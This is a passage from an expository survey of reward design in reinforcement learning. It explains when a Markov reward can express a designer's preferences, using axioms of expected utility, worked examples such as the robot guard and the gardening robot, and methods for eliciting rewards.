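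A formal objection is that any supervised problem can be written as a one-step MDP, with the input as the state, the prediction as the action and minus the loss as the reward. Maximizing expected return is then the same as minimizing expected loss. If maximizing an expected reward were enough to make a method an application of expected-utility theory, every spam filter trained on log loss would qualify, with minus the log loss as its utility. So whether a method applies the theory can't be decided from the form of its objective. The reward is a utility if it ranks uncertain outcomes as the person concerned does. The costs of 10 and 1 meet this condition if the factory owner would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed fault, even though the problem has only one step. A biomarker used as the reward may not meet it, however many steps the agent plans ahead.

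Even the use of an average is partly a habit. Holland and Tanabe see no reason in principle for machine learning to use only the mean of the loss, "aside from technical convenience and historical precedent". *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) makes a similar point about Wald's successors, who have used mean loss throughout for reasons one can only conjecture, while later work in decision theory has made the axioms behind expected utility look less compelling. Reinforcement learning has a further technical reason to keep the mean, since the Bellman equation depends on it, but this good engineering reason does not show that people ought to care only about averages.

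Reinforcement learning therefore uses expected utility as a method of calculation, and does so more fully than supervised learning, because the calculation includes actions and their later effects. Expected utility is also a standard for how to choose, but only where the rewards match somebody's preferences, and we can't establish that by solving the Bellman equation or by any amount of training.

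## Stating a goal as a ranking and checking whether a reward reproduces it

To check whether a reward matches someone's preferences, a designer must first state those preferences without using rewards. The statement will be a ranking, and the designer has to decide what it ranks. Abel and colleagues (2021) study this decision through Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent that maximizes expected return. Alice must define the task and then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. A reward function is one possible signal, which raises the question of whether any Markov reward conveys the task Alice has chosen.

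### Three kinds of task

One of their examples is a grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It is four cells wide and three high, with one wall, a cell that contains a fire and a cell that contains the goal. People usually describe the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. This picks out the best behaviour but says nothing about the rest. An agent that walks straight into the fire and an agent that never leaves its starting cell both fail to reach the goal, and Alice may think the first failure much worse. Abel and colleagues therefore propose three richer ways to state a task:

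- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice divides the deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- *A partial order on policies.* Alice says of some pairs of policies that one is better or that they are equally good. "Partial" means that she may leave other pairs unranked.
- *A partial order on trajectories.* Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of some fixed length. She might put reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above everything else, and reaching a halfway point within twenty steps next.

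A reward realizes a task if it reproduces every comparison Alice has made. When she compares policies, a policy she ranks above another must have a strictly higher value from the start state, and policies she calls equally good must have equal values from that state. When she compares trajectories, the same rule applies to their discounted returns.

The rule has two versions for a set of acceptable policies. The *equal* version requires the acceptable policies to be exactly the optimal ones. The *range* version allows acceptable policies to differ in value, provided that each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Any reward that satisfies the equal version also satisfies the range version, but for some sets, rewards can satisfy only the range version.

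These definitions assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that Alice knows it exactly, and that the discount factor is part of it. They do not account for how easily Bob can learn from the reward, so a reward that realizes a task may still be hard for him to learn from.

### Two tasks that no Markov reward realizes

For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that reproduces them. They use two environments, each with two states and two actions.

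In the first, a robot starts in a workshop, where it can stay or drive out into the yard. In the yard it can stand still or drive around. Alice accepts only one policy: stay in the workshop, and stand still if ever in the yard. A robot that follows this policy never sees the yard. Neither does a robot that would stay in the workshop but drive around in the yard. If staying earns a reward of r per step, both policies have the value r/(1 − γ), so Alice's requirement becomes

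r/(1 − γ) > r/(1 − γ),

which no number r satisfies. The difficulty comes from comparing values only from the workshop. If the robot sometimes started in the yard, a reward for standing still there would separate the two policies. Bowling and colleagues exclude the case from the outset by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce.

The second environment is more troubling because the robot visits both states. A robot guard alternates between day and night shifts, starting with a day shift, and patrols either the north or the south side of a building in each. Alice wants both sides covered and does not care which side gets the day patrol. The acceptable policies are NS (north by day, south by night) and SN, and the unacceptable ones are NN and SS.

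A Markov reward assigns four numbers here: day(N), day(S), night(N) and night(S). The value of NS, for example, is

V(NS) = [day(N) + γ·night(S)] / (1 − γ²),

and the other three values have the same form. Alice needs NS to beat NN. These policies differ only at night, so this requires

night(S) > night(N).

She also needs SN to beat SS, which requires

night(N) > night(S).

No reward satisfies both. The range version does not help, because

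V(NS) + V(SN) = V(NN) + V(SS)

whatever the four rewards are, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. Ranking two-shift trajectories instead of policies leads to the same contradiction. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transitions would not rescue the task either.

In this task, the right action at night depends on what the robot does by day, but a Markov reward for the night shift cannot depend on the day's action. Such preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that Bowling and colleagues add to the original four. Enlarging the state solves the problem. If "night after a north patrol" and "night after a south patrol" are separate states, a reward of +1 for switching sides is enough.

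If Alice has a milder wish, that the guard should not patrol the south side in both shifts, a reward can satisfy the range version of the rule but not the equal version. NN, NS and SN are now acceptable. For these three to have equal values, north and south must earn the same reward by day and the same reward by night. SS then has that value too, so no reward satisfies the equal version. A reward of 1 for each north patrol and 0 for each south patrol satisfies the range version. With γ = 0.9, the values are 10 for NN, about 5.3 for NS, about 4.7 for SN and 0 for SS. But this reward makes NN the only best policy, although Alice has no preference among the three acceptable ones.

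*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which sets of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. They are the sets formed by listing the allowed actions in each state and accepting every combination. The guard has three possible lists for each shift (north, south or both), which gives 3 × 3 = 9 sets. Four policies can form 15 non-empty sets, so there are six that no reward can make the full optimal set: the pair NS and SN, the pair NN and SS, and the four sets of three policies. The range version allows the sets of three but not the two pairs.

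The same result shows that no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction" on a grid, a task both papers mention. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is any policy that goes north in some cells and east in others. The result also implies that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

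### Thresholds on more than one reward

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that the guard's task becomes expressible if the reward has two components and Alice sets a minimum for each. Suppose each south patrol earns (1, −1) and each north patrol earns (0, 0). With γ = 0.9, Alice requires an expected discounted total of at least 2 for the first component and at least −8 for the second, so the discounted number of south patrols must lie between 2 and 8. That number is 0 for NN, about 4.7 for NS, about 5.3 for SN and 10 for SS, so only the acceptable policies, NS and SN, qualify.

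Miura proves that this always works for deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state the same expected discounted number of times as an unacceptable one. This condition excludes cases such as the workshop. The proof treats these expected numbers as the coordinates of a point, so that each policy corresponds to a point and a reward component with a minimum is a flat cut through the space. The points of deterministic policies are corners of the region of possible behaviour, so one cut can always separate an unacceptable policy from all the acceptable ones. A single cut is enough for the whole task only if no mixture of acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. It is not enough for the guard, because an even mixture of NS and SN coincides with an even mixture of NN and SS.

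The construction may need as many components as there are unacceptable policies, and it identifies which policies pass without ranking them. It also covers only the policies that Alice has classified. For example, a guard that tosses a fair coin before every shift has a discounted total of 5 south patrols, so it meets both minimums, but half the time it patrols the same side by night as it did by day.

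### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

Alice can use a procedure from Abel and colleagues instead of looking for a contradiction by hand. It finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It works because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each reward's weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. For the guard's policy NS with γ = 0.9, these weights are about 5.3 for north by day, 4.7 for south by night and 0 for the other two. The environment and the policy fix the weights, so every comparison Alice makes is a linear inequality or equation in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, can then find the rewards.

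For a set of acceptable policies in the equal version, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the weights for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least ε.
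4. Choose the rewards, within fixed limits, that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return these rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward realizes the task.

The acceptable policies need to be compared only with the fringe, which is the set of unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This keeps the problem small. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about 10¹² deterministic policies, but each has only 60 neighbours that differ from it in one state. The other unacceptable policies can be ignored because of a standard fact about MDPs, that a policy that is not optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single state, without lowering its value from any other state. Suppose that all the acceptable policies are better than every fringe policy. A series of such improvements leads from any acceptable policy to an optimal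 one. The series cannot leave the acceptable set, because it would have to pass through a fringe policy, which would be worse. The optimal policy it reaches is therefore acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy also ends at an acceptable one, so it must pass through the fringe on the way. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

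The argument also provides a quick test. If a reward realizes the set, Alice can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The guard's task fails this test because NS and SN differ in both shifts, and the policies between them, NN and SS, are not acceptable.

For partial orders, the procedure writes one constraint for each comparison. In all cases, its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which includes the length of Alice's list of policies or comparisons. A complete ranking of the policies in the 20-state example would have about 10¹² entries, so writing the task down may be harder than running the procedure on it.

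Efficiency also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a partial order on policies has a suitable reward is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The proof translates logic puzzles into reward problems. An action that leads with equal probability to one of three final states has a positive value only if at least one of those states has reward 1, so requiring a positive value is equivalent to requiring that at least one of three statements is true.

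Alice may also be unsure which environment Bob will face. The procedure can handle several environments by combining their constraints, but there may be no single reward that works in all of them, even if each environment has one that works. In the paper's example, the agent is in one of two rooms, A and B, and Alice wants it to press the first button in A and the second button in B. In one building, the first button keeps the agent in its current room and the second moves it to the other, so an agent that does what Alice wants ends up staying in A. In another building, the buttons are swapped, and the agent ends up staying in B. A reward that depends only on the room would have to favour A in the first building and B in the second. A reward for pressing the right button would work in both, so the example relies on rewards being limited to rooms. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases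 exist for rewards that depend on actions, but do not give one.

### The experiments

To find out how common unrealizable tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran their procedure on random tasks in small random environments. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much these policies differed from each other, and drew 200 tasks for each setting. By default, an environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and a task had two acceptable policies.

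In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. Rewards could satisfy the range version clearly more often than the equal version. The proportion of realizable tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies rose. It also fell as the policies became less alike, which the paper calls perhaps the most striking trend. The quick test explains why, since two policies can form a realizable set only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, each policy has 8 such neighbours among the 80 other policies, so at most a tenth of randomly chosen pairs can be realizable.

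These results show that the counterexamples are not rare, but they do not show how often a designer will run into one, because people's goals are not random pairs of policies. "Cover both sides of the building" is a natural goal that fails the check. For many other natural goals, such as reaching a place without touching the fire, what the agent should do in each state does not depend on what it does elsewhere.

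A second experiment used the Russell and Norvig grid. The agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.65 and slipped to each side with probability 0.175. Alice's task consisted of two very cautious policies. Under both, when the agent is in a cell next to the fire, it steers at right angles to the direction of travel and relies on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues computed a reward for this task and compared it with the usual one, which gives +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. They trained agents for 250 episodes of 10 steps with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, and repeated this 50 times.

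With the computed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward, they learned more slowly and their final behaviour matched those policies slightly less well. The difference in final behaviour is more informative, because it shows that an ordinary-looking reward can express a slightly different task from the one Alice has in mind. The faster learning is less surprising, since Alice had to know the right policies to compute the reward.

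### Why one optimal policy is not enough

If Alice asks only that one particular policy be optimal, a Markov reward can always make it so, provided that the policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct a reward that gives +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The reward hypothesis is true under this definition of a task, but Skalse and Abate say the problem becomes "rather trivial". Alice has to know the solution before she can write the reward, much like an expert who labels every state with the best action.

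The recipe also ranks the other policies badly. Suppose the chosen policy drives a delivery robot along a set route. A robot that takes a harmless parallel street for three steps receives three penalties, while one that stays on the route but runs a red light once receives only one. Ignoring discounting, the reward ranks the second robot higher.

Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of suboptimal policies matters because agents seldom reach the optimum. In robotics, for example, finding the best policy overall is usually infeasible, so training stops at an imperfect one, and the reward determines which imperfect policies count as progress. They therefore define a task as an order on all policies and require the reward to reproduce it. This definition is safe but stricter than most designers need, since many of those policies will never come up in training.

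Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Some agents learn while in use, so their behaviour matters throughout learning as well as at the end. A reward can give the best outcome the highest return and still rank policies wrongly. In a driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would rather leave the car parked.

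Ranking trajectories alone would not reveal this mistake. Everyone agrees that a safe trip is better than staying parked and that staying parked is better than a crash, and the reward reproduces that order. A reward that gives a crash a return of −100 also reproduces it, but then the reckless driver's expected return is −1 and staying parked is better. Driving recklessly and staying parked are equally good when a crash has a return of −90. A designer can find out whether a person would put a crash above or below that value only by asking about gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

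Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or probability distributions over them, and the coefficient measures how closely the reward's ranking matches theirs. If neither ranking contains ties, it equals the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. The four driving options form six pairs. The reward that gives −50 for a crash ranks reckless driving above parking, so for someone who prefers parking but agrees on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both rank the same option first, so checking only the best option would miss this disagreement.

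The coefficient can help people choose a reward function. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small simulated world in which an agent needs food and water. They chose a reward that led to good policies 41 percent more often when they could see the coefficient as well as the rewards, and 82 percent of them preferred to have it. With so few participants, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The coefficient covers only the comparisons a person has made, so a perfect score does not prove that the reward reproduces the person's full ranking.

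### Rewards as a notation for preferences

If only the ranking matters, a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) develops this view by comparing goals with language. The syntax of a language is the form of its expressions, and its semantics is what they mean. In reinforcement learning, rewards are the basic symbols, the discounted sum is the rule for combining them, and the meaning of the whole is a preference relation over policies. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies the same way, just as an active sentence and its passive counterpart can describe the same event.

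Two such reward functions can look quite different. In the Left–Right example from the first section, crossing from Left to Right earned −1, each later step in Right earned +1, and staying in Left earned 0. With γ = 0.9, a second reward that gives 8 for crossing and 0 for everything else expresses the same preferences, because every policy has the same value under both. Crossing at once has a return of 8 under either reward, and never crossing has a return of 0. The second reward is easier to learn from because the agent receives the benefit of crossing immediately.

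This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Abel and Ho describe as a rewriting that preserves meaning. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 0 in Left and 10 in Right. Along an endless history, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the first state, which is the same for every policy that starts there. Abel and Ho appeal to the classic result that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their own account of meaning requires the whole ranking to stay the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it does for endless tasks if the policies being compared share a distribution of starting states.

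Other changes to the rewards can alter the goal they express. Abel and Ho imagine a runner training for a marathon who gets a bonus each day for running faster than the day before. Without a matching penalty for slower days, the best plan is to repeatedly slow down and speed up again. Adding a constant to every reward can also alter the goal, as in the maze that the robot never leaves.

The 2021 theorem shows that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restate this as true of every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of deterministic policies.

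The comparison with language also helps explain why designers write rewards instead of listing preferences or policies, because goals can be combined in ways that behaviour cannot. Abel and Ho describe a rat that sometimes wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the large cheese and a small pink one. The best paths for these two goals detour to opposite sides to reach the small cheese. Averaging the paths takes the rat straight to the large cheese and misses both small ones, whereas a rat with the combined goal would visit all three. A designer can add a reward for each cheese and let the planning algorithm find the path.

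Markov rewards also suit the Bellman equation, which makes planning with them efficient. More expressive notations, such as temporal logic, can refer to the order of events. A temporal logic formula could state directly that the guard must patrol one side by day and the other by night. But to follow that formula, the guard has to remember which side it patrolled by day, and the planning algorithm has to include that memory in the state.

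## Testing preferences against the axioms and constructing the reward

The linear programs that Abel and colleagues use to find a reward require a known environment and a list of comparisons. But Alice may want to give Bob a goal before anyone knows his environment, and there may be too many policies to list. She can instead check whether her preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy a few general conditions. If they do, some Markov reward ranks policies as she does in every environment, and she can calculate it from her answers to questions about very short histories.

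### What the four vNM axioms give

The vNM axioms already guarantee a reward of a kind. They give each history h a utility u(h), so Alice can define the reward for a further step t as the change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h followed by t. This is the construction from the first section in which the intermediate terms cancel, and a small example shows its weakness. A driver goes to a town by the coast road or the motorway, then leaves by either road again. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a route of this shape as their running example. Suppose the driver enjoys the coast road once but finds it dull the second time:

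| First stretch | Utility on reaching the town | Utility if the coast road follows | Utility if the motorway follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Motorway | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The reward for leaving by the coast road is 4 − 3 = 1 for a driver who arrived by the coast road and 5 − 2 = 3 for one who arrived by the motorway. The vNM axioms allow any ranking of the four routes, so a driver in the town may need to remember which road they arrived by in order to choose well.

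A learner gets little from such a reward, because the coast road's reward after one arrival doesn't predict its reward after the other. With two roads, this only doubles the work. But the agent in the first section, with 40 possible steps, had about 10¹⁶ ten-step histories and would almost never meet the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who supplies the reward, may be unable to compute it.

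### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore add memorylessness, the condition that a shared past never changes which of two futures someone prefers. For a step t and any lotteries A and B over what may follow it,

t·A ≽ t·B if and only if A ≽ B,

where t·A means that t happens first and A follows. The driver violates this condition, preferring the motorway after the coast road and the coast road after the motorway.

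Together with the vNM axioms, memorylessness implies that

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that can follow it, where m(t) is a positive number. To prove this, fix t and let v(A) = u(t·A), the utility of doing t and then facing A. By memorylessness, v ranks lotteries exactly as u does. Like u, it is an expected value, because doing t and then tossing a coin between A and B is the same as tossing a coin between t·A and t·B. So u and v are both vNM utilities for the same preferences, and two such utilities can differ only in their origin and scale. There must therefore be numbers r(t) and m(t) > 0 with v(A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A). If we give the empty history utility 0, then r(t) = u(t), which means that the reward for a step is the utility of that step on its own.

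The converse is also true, since adding one number and multiplying by a positive one never changes an order. Alice now needs two numbers for each step, or 80 for an agent with 40 possible steps. Three steps in a row have the utility

r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃),

so the multiplier works like a discount factor, except that it can vary from step to step and can exceed 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that, in a Markov environment, an agent with these preferences has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that the utilities of infinite histories converge. By the time the agent reaches a state, its earlier steps have added a fixed amount of utility and multiplied the utility of everything still to come by a fixed positive number, and neither affects which continuation is best.

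A positive multiplier cannot represent an event after which nothing matters, such as the destruction of a robot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) includes such events by rewording the axiom so that each event either leaves the ranking of what follows unchanged or makes the person indifferent to everything that follows. Events of the second kind have a multiplier of 0.

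### Plain sums

Memorylessness does not guarantee that every step has a multiplier of 1, as an undiscounted return requires. Another driver prefers the coast road to the motorway on each stretch taken alone. The coast road has a reward of 3 on the way to the town and 6 on the way out, while the motorway has rewards of 2 and 5. But driving to the town by the coast road is tiring and halves the value of whatever follows, so its multiplier is 0.5, while the motorway's is 1. Taking the coast road both times gives 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, and taking the motorway both times gives 2 + 5 = 7, so the driver prefers the motorway for the whole trip. These preferences are memoryless, but no plain sum of rewards represents them.

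Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such cases with a stronger axiom, additivity, which concerns preferences between two lotteries. The first gives history h₁ followed by A with probability p, and C otherwise. The second gives h₁ followed by B with probability p, and D otherwise. Additivity requires the preference between them to stay the same if another history h₂ that ends in the same state replaces h₁ in both. Memorylessness preserves only the direction of the preference between A and B, while additivity also preserves its strength, measured against the fixed difference between C and D.

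The proof that additivity makes the multiplier 1 starts from a coin toss between a history h and the empty history ε, which is obviously as good as itself:

½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h.

Additivity allows us to put a step t in front of the first item on each side:

½(t·h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h.

The left side has utility ½[r(t) + m(t)u(h)] and the right side has utility ½[r(t) + u(h)]. These are equal only if m(t) = 1 or u(h) = 0. If every history that can follow t has utility 0, the multiplier makes no difference, so we can set m(t) = 1.

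Additivity is hard to judge directly, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest checking one of its consequences: when some parts of a history are fixed and others are open, the agent can optimize each open part separately and ignore the fixed ones. A task that fails this check violates additivity, but passing does not prove additivity.

Some tasks satisfy the still stronger condition that only the final state matters. This is true of chess and tennis, but not of gymnastics or diving. When the condition holds, the utility of a history is φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, so all routes between the same two states are equally good.

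### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues replace both axioms with a single one that covers plain sums and discounted sums. They also drop the assumption that the environment is Markov, so what happens next may depend on the entire history.

Their axiom compares strengths of preference, which requires a way to express strength without using utilities. Suppose that the improvement from B to A is α times as large as the improvement from D to C:

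u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + α gives

[u(A) + αu(D)]/(1 + α) = [u(B) + αu(C)]/(1 + α).

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery, so the equation amounts to an indifference that Alice can confirm or deny:

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ~ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C.

For example, the two improvements are equally large (α = 1) if a coin toss between A and D is as good as a coin toss between B and C.

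Temporal γ-indifference applies this to the passage of time. It is the condition that putting the same step t before two futures scales the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. In symbols, with w = 1/(1 + γ(t)),

w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ~ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A.

If γ(t) = 1 and A and B are equally likely histories, the person does not care which of them t delays, even if one is far better than the other.

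The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some vNM utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u(ε) = 0.

The proof is short. To get from the axiom to the formula, put h for A and the empty history for B, take utilities on both sides and multiply by 1 + γ(t). This leaves u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula with r(t) = u(t). In the other direction, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h. Any two histories h₁ and h₂ therefore satisfy

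u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂),

and rearranging this gives the axiom.

The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. A vNM utility can also be shifted by a constant, but here the utility of the empty history must be 0, which is why adding a constant to every reward can change the goal.

Bowling and colleagues connect the theorem to the two earlier results by proving that additivity corresponds to γ(t) = 1 for every step and memorylessness to γ(t) being any non-negative number. The value 0 requires the 2025 wording of memorylessness, which allows for events that end everything.

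The theorem is about finite histories, but policies may run forever. Under the rule from the first section, one policy ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well from some point on. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns an average of 2 per step in the long run while another earns 1. The second may lead for a while, but the first eventually overtakes it for good, so the policy with the higher long-run average ranks higher. If the averages are equal, a policy still ranks higher if it gains a lead in total reward and keeps it.

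The rule leaves some policies unranked. If one policy always earns 0 and another earns 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, the second policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1, so neither policy stays ahead. Alice can therefore have complete preferences between lotteries over histories without a complete ranking of policies.

### Building the reward from answers

According to the theorem, a step on its own has utility r(t), and the same step twice has utility r(t) + γ(t)r(t). Two utilities therefore give both numbers:

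r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

Bowling and colleagues' algorithm sorts the single steps, the doubled steps and the empty history by preference. It then places each outcome on a scale between the best and the worst by searching for the break-even probability, as in the earlier example of holidays and hospital. Finally, it shifts the scale so that the empty history has utility 0, and applies the two formulas. With 40 possible steps there are 81 outcomes. Sorting them takes a few hundred comparisons, and finding the break-even points to within one percent takes about seven questions each, or roughly 550 in total. This would be tedious but possible, unlike ranking 10¹⁶ histories.

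The formula for γ(t) does not work when step t has a reward of 0. Alice can then follow t with a step s that has a non-zero reward and find γ(t) from u(t·s) = γ(t)u(s).

Suppose Bob is a gardening robot. In one step he can mow a strip of lawn (x) or rake leaves for ten minutes (y), and the empty history means leaving the garden alone. Alice sets u(x) = 1 and answers two questions.

- *Raking once.* Would she rather have Bob rake for certain, or take a chance p that he mows a strip and otherwise does nothing? She is indifferent at p = 0.4, so u(y) = 0.4.
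- *Mowing twice.* Would she rather have one strip mown for certain, or take a chance p of two strips and otherwise none? She is indifferent at p = 10/19, or about 0.53. This means that (10/19) × u(xx) = 1, so u(xx) = 1.9.

The rewards are therefore 1 for mowing and 0.4 for raking, and the discount after mowing is γ(x) = 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. A similar question about raking twice would give γ(y).

These answers already determine the utility of mowing and then raking:

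u(xy) = r(x) + γ(x)u(y) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36.

The algorithm assumes that the axioms hold and includes no questions about mixed histories such as xy, so Alice has to add this test herself. She compares mowing and then raking with a lottery that gives two mown strips with probability q and one strip otherwise. The lottery's utility is 1.9q + (1 − q) = 1 + 0.9q, so if the axiom holds, she will be indifferent at q = 0.4. This matches her first answer because the new question only adds a mown strip before every outcome in the old one, which makes no difference under memorylessness.

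Suppose Alice is instead indifferent at q = 0.22, which implies that u(xy) = 1.2. No value of γ(x) fits this answer, because mowing twice requires 0.9 and mowing then raking requires 0.5. Her preferences therefore violate temporal γ-indifference, and no Markov reward on these steps represents them. An answer of 0.4 would have been consistent with the axiom, but other histories could still have violated it. With 40 steps there are 1,560 mixed histories of length two and many more longer ones, so in practice a designer can only test those that seem likely to violate the axiom.

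The explanation is that the mower picks up some of the leaves, so there is less to rake afterwards. Alice can treat raking after mowing as a separate step y′ with a reward of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This gives mowing and then raking a utility of 1 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9) = 1.2, as she wanted.

### The two-state examples and the designer's view

Bowling and colleagues use their theorem to explain why two examples from the previous section have no Markov reward. In the workshop example, Alice's requirement violates none of the axioms, but it conflicts with the assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce. She can still express the wish behind it by preferring histories in which the robot stands still in the yard. A reward can represent this preference, but it does not affect a robot that never leaves the workshop.

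Alice's preferences in the robot guard example violate temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, the day patrol can only scale her preference between the two night patrols, but hers reverses. She prefers the south at night after a north day patrol, and the north after a south day patrol.

The diagnosis changes if Alice observes more than Bob does. For this case, Bowling and colleagues define her preferences over her own histories, which are sequences of her observations. The theorem then applies with those observations as the steps. If a display shows Alice each night patrol together with the preceding day patrol, a reward for switching sides depends only on her latest observation. If Bob observes only the current shift, he sees the same south patrol sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0.

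In this version, Alice also applies the discounting by multiplying each reward by the discounts for all earlier steps, and Bob simply adds up what he receives. With a constant discount of 0.9, an event that earns a reward of 1 at the first step earns about 0.35 at the eleventh. Bowling and colleagues choose this arrangement so that the agent still receives one number per step, as usual, but they note that Alice could also send rewards and discounts separately. Either way, a goal can satisfy the reward hypothesis even if the agent could never work out the reward from its own observations. However, the goal can depend only on what the designer observes, so if Alice cannot see behind the shed, her reward cannot depend on what Bob does there.

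### Incomparable values and inconsistent answers

The elicitation assumes that Alice can answer every question. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues doubt that people always can. They ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

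A small improvement can reveal whether someone is indifferent between two things or unable to compare them. If Alice were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a good cup of coffee to the breakfast should make her prefer the breakfast. If she still has no preference, she was unable to compare them. There is then no single break-even probability to find, because she cannot choose across a range of probabilities.

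One reply is that Bob has to do something. If he can either mow or rake, his choice will in effect settle the comparison, and it is better for Alice to settle it first. This is a good reason to choose some exchange rate, but it does not show that the rate was already part of her goal. Another designer with the same values could reasonably choose a different rate and get a robot that behaves differently. This hardly matters for mowing and raking, but for justice and mercy the reward would contain a contestable decision that looks like a measurement. Robert Aumann criticized the completeness axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of people, and he developed a utility theory without it.

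People may also answer every question but contradict themselves. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others documented many ways human choices depart from the vNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving in a way that achieves it, and that their theorem applies to goals that someone can express rationally. The reply is reasonable for much everyday behaviour, since a person who overspends may still have the goal of saving. It is weaker for elicitation, because answering a question about a gamble is also a choice. The Allais paradox, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites against independence, is an inconsistency in answers of this kind.

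Alice therefore needs a way to tell a mistake from a genuine exception. She can use the axioms to find conflicts between her answers, but not to determine which answer to change. If she decides that she misread the question when she answered 0.22, she should correct her answer. If she gave that answer because the mower had already picked up the leaves, she should keep it and change the description of the steps.

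### When the past should matter

Alice could have avoided the problem with the leaves by including the state of the lawn in each observation. In other cases, the past seems to matter even if it leaves no physical trace. For example, someone who has promised to visit a friend has an extra reason to go. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies people whose patience and attitude to risk change with their habits or wealth, and cites work on people whose attitude to risk depends on past disappointments. Such preferences can satisfy all four vNM axioms, which don't restrict how someone ranks whole histories.

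Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think it reasonable that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But prediction and evaluation can require different information. The guard's shift is enough to predict the next shift, but not to judge whether a south patrol would be good. Memorylessness is a sensible default for a well-chosen state, but it is not a requirement of rationality in the way transitivity arguably is.

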